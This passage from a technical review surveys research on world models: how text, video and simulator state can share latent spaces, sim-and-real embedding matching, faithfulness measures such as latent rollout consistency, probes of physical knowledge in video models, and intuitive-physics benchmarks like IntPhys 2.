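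The navigation experiment is the closest to world modelling. In it, the network predicts a robot's next camera view after a movement described in text. To plan a route, the network samples 120 sequences of movements at a time and searches for one whose last predicted frame resembles a picture of the goal. The baseline had 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Adding 50 billion tokens of general video reduced route errors more than adding another 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Captioned images and plain text also helped. In a separate test with 200 billion tokens in total, errors had nearly stopped falling once navigation data made up 1% of the mixture, or 2 billion tokens.

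The researchers conclude that the ability to model the world comes mainly from general training. This seems right for views from a moving camera, because ordinary video has many examples of how a scene shifts when the camera turns. The evidence is weaker for objects that move by themselves, like the ball. The benefit of plain text may also have little to do with the physical world, since the movements were written as strings of numbers and more training on text could help the network read them.

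These results show that the modalities can help each other in one network, but not that they share a latent space, because the researchers never measured whether a video and a description of the same event produce similar vectors. Some results favour separating the modalities. Giving text and vision their own weights in part of each layer improved both, reducing perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) from 15.93 to 15.13 and raising an image-generation score from 0.45 to 0.47. This also increased the total weights from 1.5 to 2.3 billion, so extra capacity may explain part of the gain, although the number active for each token stayed the same.

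They also tried a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks. With this design, the network learned how much to separate the modalities. Most experts in the early layers specialised in text, while later layers had more experts for vision or for both.

### Why vision needs more data

The same researchers measured how the best model size N and amount of data D grow with computing power C, using the formulas

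N ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ Cᵇ, with a + b = 1

For an ordinary network, a and b were 0.47 and 0.53 for language, and 0.37 and 0.63 for vision. For a mixture of experts, they were 0.41 and 0.59 for language, and 0.36 and 0.64 for vision. With ten times the computing power, the best choices therefore grow as follows:

| Network and modality | Growth in model size | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, language | 3.0 times | 3.4 times |
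| Ordinary, vision | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |
| Mixture of experts, language | 2.6 times | 3.9 times |
| Mixture of experts, vision | 2.3 times | 4.4 times |

This is a problem for a shared network, which can only have one size. The ideal ratio of visual data to text grows 14-fold as an ordinary network grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold by a trillion. For a mixture of experts, the same calculation gives about 5-fold and 10-fold, counting only the parameters active for each token.

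However, the visual loss in these calculations came from still images, and predicting how objects move might need a different balance. Long extrapolations from small models are also uncertain.

### Predicting the meaning of an answer instead of its words

VL-JEPA, which Chen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, keeps text and video but changes the objective. It has four parts:

- A video encoder turns the frames into a sequence of vectors. This is V-JEPA 2, an existing model trained on video without text, and it stays frozen.
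- A predictor takes those vectors and a question, and outputs a guess at the embedding of the answer. It has 490 million parameters and starts from eight layers of a Llama language model.
- A text encoder embeds the true answer, which is the target for the predictor.
- A text decoder turns a predicted embedding into words. Training leaves it out, and the finished model uses it only when someone needs text.

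Although a JEPA doesn't need wrong answers, VL-JEPA uses them to prevent collapse, with InfoNCE as its loss.

To test VL-JEPA's training objective, Chen and colleagues trained a version of the model alongside a conventional one that predicts the answer word by word. Both used the same frozen image encoder, data, batch size and number of training steps. After 500,000 examples they performed about equally. After 15 million, VL-JEPA had a captioning score (CIDEr × 100) of 14.8, compared with 7.1 for the word predictor. VL-JEPA also ranked the right label for a video among its top five 41.0% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the word predictor. VL-JEPA had 0.5 billion trainable parameters, and the word predictor had 1 billion.

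This is good evidence that predicting embeddings is more efficient at this scale, though the comparison wasn't perfectly matched. VL-JEPA's targets came from a pretrained text encoder that already placed similar sentences close together, an advantage the word predictor lacked. The two models also chose labels differently. VL-JEPA picked the label with the nearest embedding, while the word predictor picked the label whose words had the highest predicted probability, which may favour common phrases.

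The choice of loss seems to matter as well. In smaller runs with a frozen text encoder, Chen and colleagues replaced InfoNCE with a loss that only pulls each prediction towards its target:

| Loss | Classifying videos (%) | Finding videos from text (%) | Answering questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 23.3 | 30.3 | 44.3 |
| Cosine distance to the target | 16.5 | 20.2 | 46.6 |

Using wrong answers as negative examples in training improved classification and search but not question answering. Some of VL-JEPA's lead over the model that predicts words may therefore come from contrastive training rather than from predicting embeddings.

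### Where VL-JEPA beats contrastive models

Chen and colleagues also compared the full VL-JEPA with three families of contrastive models, CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. None of the models had training specific to these tests:

| Test | VL-JEPA (%) | Best contrastive model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 19.3 | 9.3 |
| EPIC-Kitchens-100 | 21.8 | 6.4 |
| EgoExo4D | 33.2 | 13.6 |
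| COIN, single steps | 47.4 | 29.0 |
| CrossTask, single steps | 64.5 | 40.3 |
| Kinetics-400 | 64.8 | 76.4 |
| COIN, whole tasks | 79.4 | 86.0 |
| CrossTask, whole tasks | 89.6 | 97.2 |

VL-JEPA leads on the first five tests, which depend more on motion, and trails on the last three, where the answer is mostly clear from objects and settings. In Something-Something v2, for example, a label might be "pushing something from left to right", and a single frame can't show the direction. In Kinetics-400, a swimming pool is a strong clue that the action is swimming.

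This pattern can't be attributed to the training objective because the training data were so different. VL-JEPA was trained on 3.3 billion examples, and the contrastive models on between 12.8 and 86 billion. VL-JEPA's examples included machine-written descriptions of actions in a large collection of how-to videos. COIN and CrossTask also consist of instructional videos, which gave VL-JEPA an advantage on them unrelated to motion. Its video encoder had also been trained on moving images, unlike CLIP's. Chen and colleagues attribute VL-JEPA's weaker results on appearance to its having seen far fewer examples.

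VL-JEPA's accuracy on Something-Something v2 was low, at 19.3%, but rose to 73.2% after further training on data that included examples from that dataset. The video encoder was frozen, so its embeddings must already have contained much of the information about motion. Training on captions had connected only a small part of that information to words.

In another test, VL-JEPA was given pictures of a scene before and after an action and had to choose which of four clips showed the action. It was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the best of the older vision-language models tested and 25% for guessing. The shared space lets the model compare the pair of pictures directly with each clip. But this task is easier than predicting the change, because the model is given the outcome.

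### Changing only the latent space

In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of latent space makes a predictor most useful for a robot. They compared two groups of three encoders. The first group was trained to compress images so that a decoder could restore the pixels, and the second, "semantic" group was trained to produce features useful for recognition. They froze each encoder and trained a predictor of the same design on top of it, using about 60,000 demonstrations by one type of robot arm. Each predictor received two past frames and the arm's actions, and predicted the next eight frames.

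The most direct test of dynamics started from a real change in the scene. A search procedure looked for the actions whose predicted result best matched what happened, and the researchers compared those actions with the ones the robot had taken. In a second test, an existing robot controller acted inside each world model, and two vision-language models judged whether it completed its task:

| Encoder | Type | Action error, one step | Action error, four steps | Judged successful (%) |
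|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Reconstruction | 0.111 | 0.612 | 16.9 |
| VA-VAE | Reconstruction | 0.097 | 0.543 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos | Reconstruction | 0.112 | 0.661 | 24.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Semantic | 0.084 | 0.424 | 34.4 |
| Web-DINO | Semantic | 0.090 | 0.474 | 21.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | Semantic | 0.082 | 0.523 | 32.5 |

Every semantic encoder had a lower action error than every reconstruction encoder. The success rates are harder to interpret because a world model that always showed the robot succeeding would score 100%. A high rate is good only if the controller would also have succeeded in reality.

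Better image quality didn't guarantee better planning. With a larger predictor, the VAE version had the best image quality on a standard measure, but its one-step action error was still higher than that of any semantic encoder. Nilaksh and colleagues also found that the reconstruction models tended to get objects wrong, for example by inventing a basket or towel, while the semantic models kept the task right but were imprecise about geometry and contact. One semantic model, for example, didn't open a drawer far enough. For the falling ball, the equivalent of this imprecision would be reliably predicting a fall but putting the landing in the wrong place.

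Good planning evidently doesn't require an encoder trained with text. SigLIP 2 learned from captions, while V-JEPA 2.1 and Web-DINO did not, and V-JEPA 2.1 was clearly better at planning over four steps. The encoders also differ in training data and design, so this doesn't show that captions are harmful.

Compressing V-JEPA 2.1's semantic features from 1,024 numbers per vector to 96 harmed fine control. Its four-step action error rose from 0.424 to 0.548, about the same as VA-VAE's, while the judged success rate barely changed. A small shared latent space could similarly keep enough information to recognise the task but lose the detail a planner needs to choose precise movements.

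### From a sentence to a simulated movement

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to connect language with a world model trained in simulation. It combined InternVideo2, a model that embeds sentences and eight-frame video clips in one space, with a world model trained on images and actions from simulated robots. The robots' movements had no captions, so the researchers had to connect the two models without text.

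They first trained a *connector*, a network that converts the embedding of a clip into the sequence of latent states that the world model gives its frames. A sentence such as "run" should also produce suitable states if its embedding is close enough to that of a clip of a running robot, but the modality gap usually keeps the two too far apart. So they added random noise to clip embeddings and trained another network, the *aligner*, to remove it. The aligner then processes a sentence's embedding as if it were a noisy clip embedding. Finally, they trained a controller inside the world model, rewarding it when its predicted states resembled the states produced from the sentence.

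As a comparison, they trained the reverse connection, from world-model states to the vision-language space, and rewarded the controller there. They did this once with a model that embeds single images and once with InternVideo2. Averaging their results by type of task gives these scores, where 0 is a random controller and 1 an expert:

| Task | Reverse connection, single images | Reverse connection, eight frames | GenRL |
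|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Walking | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Running | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Using eight frames made a large difference to running and walking but not to standing, which a single image can show. The two vision-language models were also trained differently, so the number of frames may not explain the whole difference. GenRL's further advantage over the eight-frame version is smaller and has several possible causes, including a method for matching the timing of the two sequences.

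GenRL shows that a planner can use a sentence as a goal without captions from its own environment, but its world model learned from the simulator's pictures, not the simulator's record of positions and velocities. For the ball, this would be like rendering the simulation as video and discarding the log.

### Matching simulated and real observations

Robot researchers often have thousands of simulated demonstrations and only a few real ones. The simplest approach is to train a controller on the mixture. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, also trained the encoder to give similar embeddings to simulated and real observations of similar situations. They had no exact pairs, so their method, optimal transport, finds a soft matching within each batch. The cost of matching simulated example i with real example j is

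C(i,j) = α₁ d(zᵢ, zⱼ) + α₂ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where z is the embedding of what the camera sees, x is the position of the robot's arm, d is a distance, and the two weights α set the balance. Examples without a good counterpart can stay largely unmatched. This matters because the simulation covers many situations that the real demonstrations do not.

They tested the controllers on real robots in conditions missing from the real demonstrations, such as new textures or starting positions:

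| Training | Success with camera images (%) | Success with 3D point clouds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 0 | 17 |
| Simulation only | 0 | 48 |
| Mixture | 10 | 50 |
| Mixture with matched embeddings | 40 | 67 |

The improvement was larger for camera images, perhaps because simulated and real images look more different than simulated and real shapes do. The image result comes from just three tasks, one of which improved only from 0 to 10%. The method addresses only differences in appearance, and Cheng and colleagues leave differences in physics to future work.

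Matching scenes that look alike can cause problems when their physics differ. Suppose a robot has to catch a ball falling from a table in two simulators, one with normal gravity and one with half as much. The scenes look identical when the ball is at the table's edge, but the fall takes 0.40 seconds in the first and 0.57 in the second. If an encoder gives both scenes the same embedding, the controller can't tell when to catch the ball.

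In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulators that differed in appearance, physics or both. When appearance differed, controllers generally did better when the embeddings from the two simulators were closer, with correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. When only physics differed, such as the mass and friction of objects, the correlation was sometimes negative. On two of the three tasks, controllers did worse when only physics differed than when appearance also differed, probably because the visual difference showed the controller which simulator it was in.

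To test whether closeness between the two simulators' embeddings contributed to success, Lei and colleagues trained the encoder to push them apart. Average success fell from 52% to 47%, which supports a modest causal role. Even without this change, a small network could identify almost perfectly which environment an embedding came from, so matched embeddings still differed.

They then combined matching with a label that identifies the environment. Their published averages use the best ratio of real to simulated data for each task, which favours methods whose results vary a lot. Averaging over all three ratios avoids this:

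| Training | Real-robot success at each task's best ratio (%) | Average over all ratios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 51 | 39 |
| Optimal transport | 48 | 39 |
| Adversarial matching | 48 | 38 |
| Environment label | 51 | 40 |
| Environment label and adversarial matching | 62 | 52 |

Adversarial matching trains the encoder to fool a second network that tries to identify the environment. Neither form of matching helped by itself, but adversarial matching helped when the controller also received the label. A further adjustment when running the controller raised the figures in the last row to 70% and 54%.

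The result for optimal transport seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues. Lei and colleagues left out a part of the earlier method that selects similar simulated and real demonstrations for each batch, which could explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues' largest gains were also in unfamiliar conditions. But *AtomEgo* (2026) describes a similar test with human and robot demonstrations of the same tasks, in which optimal transport did not improve control and did the most harm in unfamiliar conditions.

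Making simulated and real embeddings match exactly seems to be a poor goal. A safer design would match the information that has the same consequences in simulation and reality and represent the differences separately, just as a designer could add private regions to a shared space for text and video. However, these experiments trained controllers, which can succeed without predicting what will happen next.

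### One recipe in seven domains

*JEPA-Anything* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies one training recipe separately in seven domains: vision, biology, clinical records, control, molecules, physical fields and weather. Each domain has its own encoder and data, and several have more than one model, so the recipe produces many separate embedding spaces. The embeddings range from 32 numbers for simulated walking robots to 768 for patient histories. Cui and colleagues note that sharing an architecture doesn't guarantee aligned representations across domains.

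The recipe divides the target embedding into several parts, usually four, and trains a separate predictor for each. If P₁ to P_K are the matrices that extract the parts, a penalty encourages them to use perpendicular directions, so that no two predictors learn the same thing. The full prediction is then approximately

ẑ = P₁q₁ + P₂q₂ + … + P_K q_K

where q₁ to q_K are the predicted parts. This becomes exact when the directions are exactly perpendicular.

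Cui and colleagues compared this with an ordinary JEPA that had the same data and encoder design. In a simplified game of Pong where an outside intervention changes one part of the game, such as moving a paddle, prediction error was 35% lower than the ordinary JEPA's. It was 13% lower when several parts changed in a combination missing from training, and 9% lower over six steps of latent rollout. Planning improved on two simulated robots but got worse on a third, a one-legged hopper.

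The prediction errors suggest that the recipe often helps, but they don't show why, because JEPA-Anything both divides the target and adds several penalties. Cui and colleagues tested a version with separate predictors and no perpendicularity penalty, but compared only the geometry of the parts, not prediction accuracy. A recipe that works in many domains is useful evidence about learning dynamics, but it provides no evidence that a video of a fall and its simulator log would have similar latent representations.

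### Text, video and simulator state together

None of these experiments aligns text, video and simulator state for the same events, and no published study seems to. MatBind, the shared space for materials, is probably the closest. It includes text and simulated measurements, but nothing like video, because the crystals in its dataset don't move.

Some recent systems connect text with physical simulation without encoding both in a shared space. *AgentDreamer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to turn an instruction into planned 3D paths for the objects in a scene, then adjusts the simulator's settings until the simulated motion follows the plan as closely as the physics allows.

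Their way of measuring the match could still be useful for studying shared spaces. They hide the motion words in an instruction and measure how much more easily a model recovers them when it also receives the simulated motion. For "a red ball ___ off a table", a simulation of the ball rolling should make "rolls" more likely. A simulation would not score higher merely for containing a red ball, because the rest of the sentence already mentions it.

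*Text2Sim* (2026) describes a system that could supply the missing data. It turns written requests into working simulations, then renders the motion and logs it. Each run could provide a sentence, a video and a simulation log of the same event. Researchers could train encoders on all three, then repeat the training with one type of data left out each time, keeping the total amount of data fixed. The requests would have to state details such as speed and height, because a shared space that required all three embeddings to agree would lose any detail missing from the text.

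## Checking learned dynamics against a simulator's true state

Researchers can also use a simulator's log to check a model that wasn't trained on it. With video alone, they can compare a prediction with what the camera recorded next, but they can't tell whether a mismatch arose because the encoder misjudged a falling ball's speed or because the predictor learned the wrong rule for falling. The simulator's log includes the true speed at every step, so they can check the learned state and the learned rule separately.

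### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model *faithful* if it meets two conditions:

- Dynamics equivariance: predicting from the current embedding gives the same result as letting the environment change and then encoding the outcome. In symbols, f̂(z(t), a(t)) = z(t+1).
- State sufficiency: different states of the environment never have the same embedding.

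A model can meet either condition and still be useless. A collapsed encoder meets the first, and an encoder that outputs the exact state meets the second even when the predictor is very inaccurate.

To measure the first condition, they use latent rollout consistency (LRC):

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z_H − ẑ_H‖² / Σ‖z_H − z̄_H‖²

Here ẑ_H is the embedding that the model predicts H steps after the start of an episode, given only the recorded actions. z_H is the encoder's embedding of what actually happened by then, z̄_H is the average of z_H, and the sums run over all test episodes. A model that predicts perfectly scores 100% at every horizon, and one that always predicts the average scores 0%.

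Suppose a model's embeddings contain the exact height and velocity of balls dropped from 0.8, 1 and 1.2 metres, but its predictor uses half the true gravity. For height alone, its LRC is 98% after 0.1 seconds, 64% after 0.2 and −82% after 0.3, so a predictor with badly wrong dynamics can still score well over a short rollout.

Each model has its own latent space, so LRC might not be comparable between models. As a check, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider converted the predicted embeddings into physical units and scored them against the simulator's true states. The two scores ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.81.

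### High reward with poor rollouts

The experiments covered three kinds of model. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing its observations and predicting rewards. TD-MPC2 predicts rewards without reconstructing observations. LeWorldModel learns only to predict the next embedding, with SIGReg to prevent collapse. The tasks were to swing a pendulum upright, to swing up a pole by moving the cart it hangs from, and to bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. Each kind of model was trained on camera images and, separately, on the simulator's true state.

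DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from images, but their rollouts were often inaccurate within a few steps. On the pendulum and cart-pole, TD-MPC2's LRC was near zero. The test episodes used random actions. LRC was usually the same or lower when each model's own controller chose the actions, even though random actions might have led to states that were rare in training. The exception was LeWorldModel with images of the arm. Its LRC collapsed under random actions but levelled off at about 70% under its own controller.

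A controller can succeed with a poor predictor if its other parts compensate. TD-MPC2 normally plans only three steps ahead and relies on a learned estimate of later rewards. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed this estimate and the other parts trained on rewards, then planned with the predictor alone. Models trained on the true state still scored about 900 out of 1,000 on the pendulum and the cart and pole, while models trained on images scored only about 550 and 400, respectively. Both kinds of model did well with the arm, but that task requires looking only one step ahead, so success on it is weak evidence of accurate long-range prediction.

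They also analysed a single large TD-MPC2 model that its developers had trained on 30 tasks, using true states as input. Across the tasks, the correlation between reward and LRC after 30 steps was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero, though with only 30 tasks a modest correlation in either direction is still possible. On most of the tasks with a simulated walker, the model earned nearly the maximum reward but had an LRC close to zero. Better predictions could still help on any one task, since the comparison is between different tasks. But the results show that a high reward is poor evidence of accurate dynamics.

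Good rollouts from images are possible. Schmidt and colleagues report that world2vec's LRC after one second averaged 96 to 98% on the same three systems.

### Two records of the same cart

Comparing images with true states directly tests two channels that record the same process. The encoders represented positions well from either channel, with errors of 0 to 7% in most cases, where 100% is the error of a network trained on shuffled answers. Errors for velocities were higher, at 3 to 22%, and the models trained on images were consistently worse.

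To find out how much this matters, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave the image encoders the true velocities of the cart and pole. At test time, the models received these only at the start of each rollout. LRC after ten steps was:

| Model | True state (%) | Images (%) | Images and true velocity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 29.6 | 80.8 |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

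Adding velocity to a single frame greatly improved TD-MPC2's early predictions, but its LRC fell from 79.5% after ten steps to 5.0% after 30, compared with 83.4% for the model trained on true states. DreamerV3 got worse, possibly because its encoder received the velocities but its predictor didn't. LeWorldModel's reward rose only from 151 to 178, compared with the 757 it earned from true states. Accurate short rollouts aren't enough for this task because swinging the pole up takes much longer than 30 steps.

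LeWorldModel also had an LRC of 79.4% with one frame and no velocity, although its embeddings then contained essentially no information about velocity. The test episodes start almost at rest, which probably makes the first few steps easier to predict.

Images are also a complicated function of the true state. To test the effect of this alone, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the five numbers that describe the cart and pole with an invertible network of up to three layers, which preserves all the information, and trained new models on the result. LeWorldModel solved the task with no scrambling or one layer, but failed with two or three, and its LRC fell too. This is cleaner evidence than the comparison with images, because the version of LeWorldModel for true states had a different encoder and predictor from the original. However, they used only one scrambling network of each depth, so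 the model might fail at a different depth with other networks.

This is a problem for shared latent spaces because a model may learn good dynamics from one channel and poor dynamics from another, even when both channels determine the state completely.

### What a probe can establish

A *probe* is a small model trained to estimate a chosen quantity, such as the ball's speed, from frozen embeddings. If it succeeds on new examples, the embeddings contain information about that quantity. The predictor may still use that information incorrectly, or not at all.

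Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrate this with a planner that has no learned parts. They gave it the exact state of the cart and pole and the simulator's own rule for what happens next, then added random noise to the rule. Because the embedding was the state, a probe read it perfectly at every noise level, but the reward fell as the noise increased. They also tried the reverse, with an exact rule and a noisy encoder. Both the probe's accuracy and the reward could then stay high while LRC collapsed.

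*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) concludes from probes that the model's latent space encodes meaningful physical structure. This is compatible with the model's failures at swinging up the pole, since probing the encoder doesn't test long rollouts.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because a stronger probe might succeed. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, trained three kinds of probe on frozen features from V-JEPA, a video model that predicts embeddings. They tested the probes on pairs of similar videos with opposite answers to a question about physical plausibility, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe got both videos right. A linear probe scored 47.5%, a small neural network 87.7%, and a probe that could compare different moments 95.0%. The first two received features averaged over the whole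 clip, which may have hidden some of the information from the linear probe. But a powerful probe can work out an answer that the video model never computed.

### Readable and used

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, tested the difference between reading and using with several sensory channels. In their simulator, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. The object's velocity v follows

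m dv/dt = f_contact − γmv + f_wall

where m is the mass and γ the drag. The contact force is proportional to the stiffness k. Without contact, the object's speed decays as e^(−γt), so drag shows only while the object glides. Stiffness barely changes the motion and shows mainly in the finger's sense of touch.

All their models predicted future embeddings. Some also received touch and the finger's own position and velocity, and some had to predict the raw readings of those sensors. A linear probe explained these shares of the variance, where the figures for mass and stiffness refer to their logarithms:

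| Inputs | Sensor readings to predict | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, touch, finger motion | Touch, finger motion | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Giving a model touch data as input did not make stiffness any more readable, but training it to predict touch did, even when it never received touch as input. This is probably because the encoder also produces the embeddings that the predictor has to match, so it can drop touch from both the predictor's input and its target without penalty. Using raw sensor readings as the target prevents this. For a model of the falling ball, this suggests that adding the simulator's log as an input might achieve little, and that the model should be trained to predict the log.

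Even 0.50 is well below what is possible from the raw sensor readings, since a network that Tan and colleagues trained directly on them recovered stiffness with a score of 0.78. Without such a reference, a low probe score could simply mean that the readings don't contain enough information about the quantity.

Predicting further ahead also helped. In one comparison of image-only models, adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead raised the velocity score from 0.30 to 0.64. Three separate one-step predictions with the same total weight in the loss reached only 0.39.

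To test whether a model used each hidden quantity correctly, they measured how much its forecasts changed with that quantity, relative to the simulator's outcomes. A ratio of 1 means the forecast changes as much as the simulator's outcome does, and 0 means the forecast ignores the quantity. A linear probe could only weakly recover drag from the model in the last row, yet the model's predicted glide distance shortened with drag at almost the right rate, with a ratio of 1.04. Another model had extra training targets that made drag almost perfectly recoverable during glides, but it predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. So a linear probe can miss information that the predictor uses, or find information that the predictor uses wrongly.

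### Speed and direction inside video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of two much larger models, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2, the latter trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. They used simulated videos of a single ball with known velocity and acceleration.

Speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through. The ability to tell possible from impossible events appeared at the same depth, peaked in the middle layers and weakened towards the output. Oyama and colleagues found a similar decline for the order of events, so using the last layer as the embedding, as is usual, may discard useful information about motion.

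Joseph and colleagues also suppressed attention between nearby patches and moments in V-JEPA 2, only in the layers where direction appears. In the strongest version, the probe's score for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying still images barely changed (33.7% to 33.1%). This is good evidence that these layers compute direction by comparing nearby parts of the video.

They argue that the models, unlike a physics engine, don't reuse a compact set of physical variables across tasks. Direction of motion was spread over 40 to 50 dimensions, and the directions in the embedding space that a probe used for motion were nearly perpendicular to those that separated possible from impossible events. The second finding seems to be weaker evidence than they suggest, because a network could use a ball's direction of motion to detect an impossible reversal and store the result elsewhere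 in the embedding space.

When they altered all of the dimensions that encode direction, they could set a probe's reading of the direction to within half a degree. They measured only that reading, and didn't test whether the model would then predict that the ball moves in the new direction.

### Orbits and gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts accurately has learned the underlying law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of planet and sun positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the next positions.

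Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses. Isaac Newton explained them with a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test for Newton's version, Vafa and colleagues gave the model the correct force at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits and trained it to predict the rest. The predictions were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in many solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. In five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none resembling Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass.

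A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law from every sample. This control matters because a formula search returns some formula for any set of numbers. The odd formulas may therefore not be laws the transformer learned, but their disagreement is evidence that it had no single law.

In these simulations, a planet's mass has no effect on its orbit, so positions alone can't reveal the force on it. Vafa and colleagues therefore supplied the force at two points of each test orbit, so the model only had to work out the effect of distance. They trained a second model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

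This test differs from an ordinary probe because it measures what a model learns easily. In its general form, the test involves fine-tuning the transformer on 100 small invented datasets in which the answer depends only on the true masses, relative positions and velocities. A model organised around those variables should give similar answers for similar states. The transformer often failed to do this, and it also often gave similar answers for very different states.

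Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the set-up was partly at fault. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and the best linear readout of position from its word vectors had an R² of 0.86. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates directly and added noise to the inputs during training, which kept errors from building up over long predictions.

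They then varied how many past positions the network received, and used linear probes to look for the force and for the shape of the ellipse:

| Past positions | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history, the network can fit an ellipse and continue it. With two positions, it can't, and it has to work out the acceleration, since the next position is approximately

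r(t+1) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−1) + acceleration × Δt²

In this setting, the networks with longer histories predicted more accurately even though they represented force less precisely. But if something pushed the planet off course, an ellipse would fail to predict where it went, while the force would still help.

The reply shows that an ordinary transformer can represent force, but on an easier problem. Every planet in the new data orbits a sun of the same mass. The suns in the original data had different masses, and two positions aren't enough to tell a heavy sun from a light one. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is unclear whether their network would pass it.

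### Larger systems and real recordings

The pendulum, the cart and pole, and the arm each have only three to six state variables and no randomness, so success on them might not extend to harder systems. Across the 30 tasks of the large TD-MPC2 model, LRC tended to fall as the number of state variables rose (correlation −0.53).

Most of the models also learned from a single channel, and none used text. PokeWorld comes closest to combining channels, and Tan and colleagues repeated part of that work on recordings from real robots. As in the simulator, force remained readable when the model both received it as input and had to predict it. The real robots had force sensors to check against, but no sensor gives an object's true stiffness, so much of the PokeWorld analysis can't be repeated outside simulation. A model can also match a simulator perfectly and still be wrong about real objects, for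 example if the simulator leaves out bouncing.

The check is harder still for models that generate video. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that built world models and found only 6 whose models let a user query an object's state or a physical parameter while the model is running. With the rest, a researcher has to measure the ball's predicted speed from the generated frames or train a probe to estimate it.

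## Tests of physical reasoning in multimodal models

Researchers can test a model's behaviour even when it doesn't expose its internal state. They can give it a picture of a ball near the edge of a table and check whether it predicts, describes or draws a fall. Such tests can also provide evidence about whether the model represents text and video in a shared space. If it uses the same knowledge of falling for both, it should do about equally well on the same problem in either format. A large difference would suggest that the knowledge is separate, or that the model can't apply it to one of the formats.

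### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this method to V-JEPA. The model receives the first part of a clip and predicts the embeddings of the frames that follow. Its "surprise" is the average difference between the predicted embeddings, ẑ, and the encoder's output for the actual frames, z:

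surprise = average of |ẑ(t) − z(t)|

One kind of test uses two videos of a ball rolling behind a screen. The ball comes out in one video but never reappears in the other. V-JEPA gets the pair right if its prediction error is greater for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models of the time did little better than untrained networks.

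Untrained networks are a better baseline than 50% because superficial differences between the videos can reveal part of the answer. On GRASP's videos about whether objects need support, untrained networks averaged 58%, while a smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98%. This V-JEPA model also beat untrained networks at detecting that a hidden object had vanished, but it did not beat them on collisions or on InfLevel-lab's tests of gravity and solidity.

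Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made the test harder with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in it:

| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | Possible | Impossible |
| No brick | Impossible | Possible |

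Each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. A model whose surprise is always greater when the ball changes course would get one pair right and the other wrong, for a score of 50%. Some of the results were:

| | Original IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos-4B, a video generator | 85.4 | 49.4 |
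| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering in words | 56.4 | 55.6 |

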